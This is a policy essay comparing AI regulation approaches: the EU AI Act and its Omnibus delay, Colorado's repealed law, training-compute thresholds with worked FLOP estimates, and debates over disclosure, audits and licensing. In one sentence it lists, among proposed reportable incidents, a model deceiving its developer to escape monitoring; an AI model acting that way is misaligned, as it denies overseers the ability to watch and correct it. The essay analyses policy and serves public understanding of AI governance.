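The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by use, banning a few practices and placing heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Because a general-purpose model has no fixed use, the draft placed almost no duties on its developer unless the developer adapted the model for a use on the list.

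The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, later proposed some duties for these developers. But a developer could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues objected that this would let large companies use a standard disclaimer to shift responsibility onto smaller customers. They wanted regulation throughout a product's life, from the collection of training data to its final use.

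Many of the people who wrote the brief work on present harms, including researchers from the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, is a prominent critic of the focus on human extinction. According to the Mozilla Foundation, 57 organisations and individuals signed it. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, took a similar position. It called talk of AI bringing doom a "red herring" and, in the same statement, demanded rules for general-purpose AI.

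Catastrophic-risk groups also wanted general-purpose models covered. The Future of Life Institute (2023) asked lawmakers to keep the definition of general-purpose AI broad enough to include systems that threaten elections or global security, and to cover systems that can act, for example by creating dangerous chemicals. The dispute over regulating models or uses therefore does not divide these groups from present-harm groups. Both wanted duties on developers, present-harm groups mainly because training can introduce bias and catastrophic-risk groups mainly because it can introduce dangerous abilities.

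The main resistance in the final negotiations came from governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy called for codes of conduct for developers of foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models), with no penalties at first (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). The three governments wrote that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", according to TechInformed, and suggested that developers publish information about their models on standard cards. European developers, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed for lighter rules.

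The three governments had used the best argument for use-based rules to oppose binding duties on developers. A civil-rights group that makes the same argument can therefore end up helping companies it wants to regulate, which gives it a tactical reason to ask for rules on both models and uses.

In December 2023, negotiators compromised by keeping the list of high-risk uses and adding two tiers of binding rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out the duties. All developers of these models must document them for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though developers that publish their models openly are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of the most capable models, which the act presumes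 to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights.

The model rules also help with the hiring case. A vendor that receives proper documentation is more likely to find out why its tool favors men, and it can complain to the Commission if the developer withholds that documentation. But protection against discrimination was less secure at the model level. While experts were drafting a code of practice for developers, several of the act's negotiators protested that the draft had made assessing risks to fundamental rights voluntary.

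### What happened to the European rules

The act became law in August 2024, with different starting dates for different duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Euronews (2025) reported that the delay covered AI that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

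| Rules | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | In force, and the Commission can enforce them |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | In force since 2 December 2026 |

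Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the official reason for the delay was that the technical standards and guidelines companies needed were not ready. Rights and consumer groups had rejected this reasoning a year earlier. In 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), they said that industry representatives were mainly responsible for the late standards and that parts of industry were using the lateness as an excuse.

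The groups had more success over a public register. A company whose product is on the high-risk list may exempt itself by deciding that the product poses no significant risk, but it must enter the exemption in the register. The Commission proposed to abolish this requirement. A coalition of rights, consumer and labour organisations replied in *A call to EU legislators*, published by the European Disability Forum, that the change would save an average company €100 by the Commission's own estimate. The Parliament and the Council both restored the requirement in their negotiating positions, though with less information in the register, according to an open letter published by EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups.

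Enforcement of the model rules began on schedule on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models and order developers to reduce risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, including their number and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

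### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was a use-based law similar in approach to the EU's high-risk rules. It required companies to take care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as hiring, and to assess the effects of the systems they used. The state postponed its start date from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then challenged the law in federal court, and on 27 April the court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

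Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the court case delays it. It had broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and its sponsors included the state senate's majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, who also sponsored the 2024 act. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the retreat to a wider concern about overregulation, and cites the EU's delay and the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws as other signs of it.

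The replacement still regulates uses, but it requires much less of companies. It drops the impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining requirements are mainly transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. In the hiring example, the old law would have given the employer a strong reason to look for the ratio of 0.6. Under the new law, a rejected woman learns that software played a part and can ask for a person to review her case, but she is the party least able to see the pattern.

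The new law does give companies one further reason to be careful. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it voids contract clauses that would let a company, such as a vendor or an employer, make the other party pay for the company's own discriminatory use of the technology.

### Who defended which rules

Catastrophic-risk groups have defended Europe's high-risk rules, and rights groups have defended the model rules, so neither side cares only about the harms it focuses on. The two causes were still closely connected in July 2025, when The Future Society, an organisation that concentrates on advanced AI, signed the letter against delay alongside EDRi, Amnesty International and BEUC, the main European consumer organisation. The signatories opposed postponing any part of the act, including the high-risk rules. They also complained about industry's influence on the code of practice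 for general-purpose models.

This cooperation became harder to find once the delay was a concrete proposal. In April 2026, about forty organisations, not including The Future Society, signed the letter EDRi published, which asked the EU to reject the changes and dealt mainly with high-risk uses. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders to demand full enforcement of the rules for the most advanced models. They also asked for more capacity to check developers' claims and for an international board on AI stability. Uuk's list of requests does not include an earlier start for the high-risk rules.

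The Future Society may not have received an invitation in April, and by November the delay was already law, so a protest would have achieved little. Still, the letters suggest that a group will readily defend the whole act when it only has to sign a letter, but will concentrate on its own part when it has to choose what to ask for. Neither camp can safely count on the other to campaign hard for its rules.

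### Whether the dispute is negotiable

Better evidence could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could give several vendors the same biased model, ask each to build a hiring tool on it, and measure how much bias remained. If the vendors could reliably remove the bias, Gebru and her colleagues would have one less reason to demand rules for developers. But no such result would persuade a civil-rights group to accept a law that did not cover hiring tools, or a catastrophic-risk group to accept one that did not cover the developers of the most capable models.

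The two kinds of rule are also easy to combine, because they place duties on different companies at different stages. The EU combined them without asking either camp to give up its main demand. Introducing the rules in stages was riskier. The EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's original act both had late starting dates, and lawmakers weakened or postponed them before they took effect. The Omnibus rolled back nothing that was already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes.

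Two cases are too few to show that the starting date made the difference. Use-based rules also apply to far more businesses, including ordinary employers and banks, so they have more opponents. Even so, a group that agrees to a later starting date for the rules it cares about is conceding more than it may seem.

There is less evidence that groups will give up their own rules in return for a gain elsewhere. The Omnibus combined the delay with new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* called these harms "real and severe" but still condemned the deal, saying that a headline ban should not distract from delayed safeguards and new loopholes. But AlgorithmWatch had no vote in the negotiations and nothing to lose by objecting, so its refusal is weaker evidence than one from a group able to block the law.

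Past conduct also suggests that the choice between regulating models, uses or companies is mostly secondary, and that groups can bargain over it as long as the law still covers the harm they were founded to prevent. In April 2026, rights groups still wanted the EU to reject the whole Omnibus, even though both the Parliament and the Council had agreed to restore the register. None of the groups had shown the same attachment to a particular legal trigger. AI Now and AlgorithmWatch asked for duties on developers as well as users when they concluded that discrimination could begin in the model.

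## Compute thresholds as the line for extra duties

A legislature that regulates models must decide which ones to cover, since few people want to require safety reports from graduate students. The European Union and three American states draw the line mainly by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Laws write these numbers as powers of ten, so 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times as much computation as 10²⁴.

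### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for some large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (here, the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations each weight takes part in per token: about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations when the training program works out how to adjust the weights.

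Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same figure.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has about 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion of them are active for any one token. Only the active ones add to the computation, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens:

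6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. For example, 25,000 chips that peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 10⁷ seconds (about 116 days) perform 10²⁶ operations. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, without breaking the rules on estimation.

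### From the estimate to the duty

In the EU, the developer must estimate the model's training compute before the main training run. If it expects to pass 10²⁵ operations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the estimate and the method used. The AI Act then presumes that the model is among the most advanced and so poses "systemic risk", the act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from such models.

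The developer can contest the presumption, for example with test results suggesting that the model is much weaker than the leading ones. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rebut the presumption by arguing that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to fulfil the duties, not grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as subject to the extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* summary, the developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

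Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of compute. Unless Meta rebuts the presumption, it must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Meta also has the duties of any developer of general-purpose models, and publishing the weights does not exempt it from any of these requirements.

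DeepSeek has only the ordinary duties for DeepSeek-V3, because the model's training compute was under 10²⁵ FLOP but over 10²³, the level at which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. DeepSeek is exempt from most of the documentation duty if the model's licence counts as free and open-source and the company meets the other conditions. Both models reached the market before August 2025, so their developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

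### The lines in force

| Rule | Line in FLOP | Main consequence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | 10²³, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | The model normally counts as general-purpose | In use, not legally binding |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
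| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar to New York, with yearly independent audits | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |

The three state laws also have a revenue test. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has some duties whatever its size, but the heavier ones apply only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard.

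None of the states adopted the EU's rebuttable presumption. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, a general-purpose model above 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier model", and one below that is not, however capable it is. The Commission can change the EU's threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In Illinois, the responsible agency can recommend changes to the law in its yearly reports, but the legislature has to make them.

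The laws also differ on what happens when a second company modifies a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, that company normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the total used to train most models. The Illinois law instead adds the compute used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) to the original total, so a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations can pass the threshold when it is later fine-tuned.

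Nobody has published a reliable count of the models above each line today. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 models that Epoch believes used at least 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that it could not rule out. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶, had estimates above 10²⁶. The totals must be higher now. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a developer whose largest run was 5 × 10²⁵ in mid-2025 would have reached 4 × 10²⁶ or more by December 2026.

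Outsiders struggle to improve on such estimates because many developers no longer publish the details. Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator using the method could not reliably tell a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP from one trained with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

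### Compute as a first filter

The standard defence of these thresholds comes from Heim and Koessler, who argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should be a first filter. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and so potentially more dangerous. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but can't test for dangerous abilities until the model exists. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing any trade secrets. And because compute is expensive, the burden falls on companies that can afford it. Since compute is cheap to measure, it can be used to select models for a more expensive examination. The results of that examination, rather than the compute figure, should determine what the developer has to do.

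Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticized this reasoning the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that smaller models were regularly outperforming larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, performed better than Falcon 180B, released in 2023. By the formula above, Falcon used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens), while Llama used about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much. Hooker did not reject thresholds altogether, but she wanted them to be adjusted as the field changed and to form part of a broader index of risk.

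Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim himself, concede much of this in a later study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were better at predicting text. But compute is only weakly linked to performance on many tasks taken together, and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. That is awkward for catastrophic-risk groups, because helping someone grow a pathogen is a single task. Erben and colleagues still judge compute the best measure available before release, and recommend using it to find the ten or twenty most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of danger.

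### Reasoning, distillation and falling costs

Since 2024, developers have made models much more capable by letting them reason at length before they answer. This computation happens when someone uses the model, so none of the laws in the table counts it. If a developer lets its model write ten times as much reasoning, the model may solve problems it previously failed, but its legal position stays the same. The laws do count the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that teaches a model to reason well. According to Erben and colleagues, about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model went to training after the initial phase. They add that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

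Distillation is a more direct way under the line. A developer has a large model, the teacher, write answers and trains a smaller model, the student, on them. The student acquires much of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the computation. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B writes 2 trillion tokens and a developer trains a student with 30 billion parameters on them:

- Training the student takes 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.
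- Writing the text takes about 2 × (405 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since a model that is only writing skips the four operations used to adjust each weight.

The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher. They include the compute used to write the text if the text is not public, which brings the student's total to about 2 × 10²⁴, still well under 10²⁵. Discarded text also counts, so if the developer had the teacher write ten versions of everything and kept only the best, the writing alone would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ and put the student over the line. Two identical small models could therefore have different duties depending on how much text their developers discarded.

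New York's original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 removed the clause and aligned the definition with California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The change favoured makers of cheap, capable models and anyone who wanted the same rules in both states.

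The cost of using a model is also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a dangerous answer that takes $1,000 worth of reasoning today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two. The compute needed to train a model may fall more slowly. If it fell threefold a year, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵ in just over two years. If it fell 13-fold a year, that would happen in about 11 months.

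A fixed compute threshold can still identify most of the newest and largest models, because developers have tended to use efficiency gains for bigger training runs. It is much worse at tracking an ability once models need less compute to achieve it. Hooker was right about this weakness, and reasoning at run time has made it more serious. But Heim and Koessler proposed the threshold as a filter for deciding which models to examine, and a filter that misses some models can still be useful if regulators have another way to reach them. The EU can designate models below the threshold, but the state laws include no equivalent power, so their filter has to be more accurate.

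### Why allies divide

For groups focused on catastrophic risk, a high compute threshold has political as well as technical advantages. Start-ups, universities and ordinary employers have little reason to fight a bill that does not apply to them. California State Assembly staff listed three sponsors of SB 53: Encode Justice, a youth-led group; the Secure AI Project, which works on severe risks from advanced AI; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. Anthropic also supported the bill. Despite its high threshold, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which both represent technology companies, opposed it.

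For a group concerned with discrimination, the same line leaves out most of the problem. A program that ranks job applicants might use a small language model with 100 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. Training the model would take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 17 million times below the state threshold. Even if legislators lowered the line a millionfold, it still wouldn't cover this program, but it would cover many harmless research projects.

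The Leadership Conference's demands for bias testing and transparency mostly concern companies that will never train a model using close to 10²⁶ operations. The Leadership Conference, AlgorithmWatch and the AI Now Institute have no need to oppose a compute threshold, but a law that imposed duties only above that threshold would give them little of what they want.

People who worry about catastrophe also disagree among themselves about where to set the line. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶, arguing that 10²⁵ would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would stretch the regulator's staff. Yet the legislative findings in another bill in the Illinois General Assembly warn that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk. The line should rise as the largest models grow if the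 aim is to see what is coming, but it should fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to cover every model that could help with a weapon.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could tie the threshold to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. On Epoch AI's list, this rule would have put the line at 4.6 × 10²⁵ in mid-2025 and covered six of the models with a numerical estimate. But a developer's extra duties for a model could then lapse because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even though the developer's own model was no less dangerous than before.

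### Other ways to draw the line

The state laws' revenue test exempts small businesses from the extra duties and is easy to check from company accounts. But it also exempts a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells almost nothing. Such a company could train the world's most capable model and have only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. A revenue test alone would also cover large companies that don't develop AI, such as supermarkets, so the states apply it only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold.

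A test of the whole company's spending, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's line of $1 billion a year, would cover the well-funded start-up. Spending on a single model is a less stable measure. New York's original law covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute. The 25,000 chips in the earlier example would run for about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million and the law would apply. At $1, the same run would cost about $69 million and fall outside the law. Without regular adjustment, a dollar threshold exempts increasingly capable models as computing gets cheaper, which benefits their developers.

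Capability tests come closest to what catastrophic-risk groups want to measure. A law could impose extra duties on the developer of any model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, however little the model cost to train. This would cover a dangerous distilled model and exempt a large but less capable one, so it would help companies with wasteful training methods and hurt small developers with efficient ones. Outside testing firms would gain business. But a regulator can apply such a test only after training, when someone may already have stolen the model, and somebody has to test all the small models to find which ones qualify. A compute threshold avoids that extra testing, so the two work better together.

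The number of users, or "reach", matters most to groups worried about widespread everyday harm, such as consumer and child-safety organisations. A cheap chatbot that millions of teenagers use may do more damage than a powerful model with a hundred customers. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a Joint Research Centre study that recommends counting users for this reason. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider reach when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Under the act's annex, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

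Counting users would favour new developers, who have few, and would put more duties on popular consumer products. It would do less for rejected job applicants, because the users of a hiring program are recruiters. A program with 200 registered users might sort half a million applications a year. A civil-rights group would gain more from a rule that counted the people a system affects, but the developer of a general-purpose model often can't know how many there are, since its customers make the decisions.

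CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, makes a broader objection in its 2025 paper on the AI Act. The act began with a technology-neutral definition of AI systems based on their context, and CERRE considers the use of a single numerical measure for general-purpose models a significant departure from that approach. None of the alternatives fully answers this objection, because each also uses a number to stand in for harm. The alternatives track different harms and so help different groups.

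### The number and the use of size

A dispute over whether the line should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ looks negotiable by nearly all of the four questions. Better evidence about which models can do serious damage would narrow it, but supporters would first have to agree whether they want to watch the frontier or cover every dangerous model. They could also easily settle on a number in between. Halfway between the two exponents is about 3.2 × 10²⁵, which would still cover Llama 3.1 405B. Legislators can also set lighter duties at a lower level, as the EU has done.

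Supporters could also accept a higher threshold in exchange for stricter duties. New York dropped its yearly independent audits when it adopted California's definitions, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois became the first state to require them. Both states use a threshold of 10²⁶. A catastrophic-risk group could reasonably prefer that high threshold with audits to a lower one without them.

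Past conduct supports the same conclusion. The Commission first proposed 10²² as its line for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and raised it tenfold after a consultation. It explained that some of the models it had used to set the lower figure were non-commercial research projects, which it did not think the act should cover. Because officials rather than advocacy groups made that concession, it is only indirect evidence of what the groups would accept.

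Whether to use compute at all is a different dispute. Even if training compute predicted catastrophic risk perfectly, a civil-rights group could still object that the hiring program was exempt, and that no practical threshold would be low enough to cover it. The group might accept compute as one trigger among several, with separate duties for hiring and lending, or it might support a threshold in return for a second law on those uses. In both cases it would accept compute as a way to assign extra duties, but not as the limit of what the state regulates.

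Support for SB 53 fits this interpretation. The Assembly's staff described a large coalition of civil-society, labour and AI safety groups behind the bill, which had a compute threshold of 10²⁶. SB 53 left California free to regulate hiring software in other laws, so labour and civil-society groups could back it without giving up that aim. Their support is therefore good evidence that they will accept a high threshold in a bill about catastrophic risk, but weak evidence that they would accept one in a bill meant to be the only law on AI.

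## Licensing, disclosure and liability

After deciding which developers or uses a law covers, lawmakers must decide what it requires. The mildest option is to make developers publish information about their models, and the most severe is to forbid them from building the models. Supporters of regulation argue most about licensing, under which a company must wait for official permission. Courts, by contrast, apply liability after someone has suffered harm.

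### From disclosure to prohibition

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What the state must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plan and test results | Whether they are true and complete | The developer leaves out what matters |
| Incident reporting | Tell an agency about serious failures | Which failures are serious | Reports come late or never, and the harm has already happened |
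| Audit | Let outside experts check its tests and records | Which auditors are competent and independent | The developer picks a lenient auditor |
| Licensing | Wait for permission to train or release a model | How to tell an acceptable model from a dangerous one | The agency approves dangerous models or blocks useful ones |
| Prohibition | Stop, or never start | Who is building the forbidden system, and where | Secret or foreign projects continue |

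Lawmakers can introduce disclosure requirements most quickly. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 and judged its publication requirements the easiest part to enact, because companies and state laws already provide templates. But under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would write its own safety plan, report on it, and decide what to withhold as a trade secret or security risk. Khan recommends that developers also file a confidential, unredacted report with a regulator.

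Incident reporting rules have to define which incidents count. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers have 15 days to report critical incidents, including theft of a model's weights and cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Agreeing on such a list can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan points out that four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. Even so, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in late June 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

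A company that promises very little in its safety plan can pass an audit that checks only whether it kept its promises. Companies may also shop for a lenient auditor. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate auditors and assign the best ones to developers at random. Even with these weaknesses, audits and incident reports have an advantage over heavier forms of regulation. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Neel Guha and colleagues, argued that these tools let a government learn about risks and check companies' claims without drastically increasing its own capacity.

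Licensing requires the state to make the judgement itself. The usual comparison is with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews a company's trials and decides whether it may sell a drug. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this approval regulation, meaning that a product needs a licence and the licence depends at least partly on required experiments. They found that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, fits this method badly in several ways. For example, the product is hard to define, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the possible harms.

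An agency can require a licence before a company trains a model or only before it releases one. Before training, the agency has no model to test and must judge the company's plans and record. Before release, the agency can look at test results, but the model already exists and the company may be using it internally.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

The modern dispute began in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*). The agency would also be able to revoke licences.

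Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led that subcommittee, and in September 2023 they published a framework for legislation. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue.

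The fullest argument for licensing came that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from AI companies, universities and research institutes. They identified three problems with the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and the abilities can spread quickly when others copy or steal the model. They proposed safety standards, a register that would show governments who was building such models, and a way to make companies comply, such as licensing them or giving a supervisor power to punish those that broke the standards.

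Whether a regulator requires a licence in advance or acts only after a breach matters most when the harm is irreversible. After a breach, the regulator can fine the company but can't recall a model that criminals have already copied.

### Capture, concentration and expertise

Some of the strongest objections to licensing came from people who also wanted AI companies to face more scrutiny. In June 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in AI as Normal Technology. They compared licensing to nuclear non-proliferation, since it would allow only approved organisations to build the best models, and argued that this would benefit companies already in the lead. Guha and colleagues also wrote, in Stanford HAI's summary of their work, that licensing could fall hardest on developers with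 few resources, impede useful safety research and give a handful of companies more market power.

A fixed licensing cost would weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If a licence costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and delay, that would be 0.2% of the annual budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but 20% for a challenger that spends $100 million. The larger company also has more staff to advise the agency on what the tests should be. Regulators who depend on such advice may come to see the industry's problems as the companies do, which political scientists call regulatory capture.

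Supporters of licensing can exempt a start-up by setting a high threshold, but if it grows past that threshold, it will face the cost of audits and pre-release evaluations, which Khan compares to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier tier. Whether this cost keeps newcomers out depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. Public money could cover the testing, or all developers could pay into a common fund, as Anthropic suggests for independent evaluations.

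Another reply is that licensing can hardly be both unenforceable and fatal to competition, because a company that can ignore the rule isn't kept out by it. These objections are in tension, but both could hold if some companies comply and others don't. An honest start-up may wait a year for a licence while a secretive or foreign developer carries on without one. Licensing would then reduce competition among law-abiding companies without containing the danger.

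Weak state expertise may be the easiest of the three objections to meet. Guha and colleagues noted that licensing would need a dedicated agency, clear criteria and standards for testing, which could take years to create. But Khan counts only about five frontier developers in the United States. With so few, a government team might assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. The team would still need access to the models, staff who understand the latest methods, and ways to share classified information with software testers.

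A company's support for regulation doesn't show who would benefit from it. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in June 2026 for a government power to block dangerous releases, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, had already accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*. But a company may gain from a rule that also protects the public. A better test is to ask, for each clause, who writes the standard, whether a newcomer can meet it and who pays.

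OpenAI and Anthropic made different proposals within eight days of each other. Under OpenAI's framework, a federal body would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. Anthropic set out options under which an agency could fine a developer, prohibit further releases or restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, the agency might have to go to court first, or act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an outside evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Even Anthropic's proposal would not create a full licensing system, since a developer that met its duties could release a model without waiting for approval.

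### Prior approval for everyday harms

Prior approval also had supporters outside the catastrophic-risk groups. In August 2023, the AI Now Institute, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center published *Zero Trust AI Governance*. It would make companies prove at every stage that their systems were not harmful, and it used drug regulation as a model for the largest systems. AI Now returned to the comparison a year later in *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. Two of its themes were that prior approval forces companies to produce information they would not otherwise gather, and that the FDA evaluates drugs for effectiveness as well as safety.

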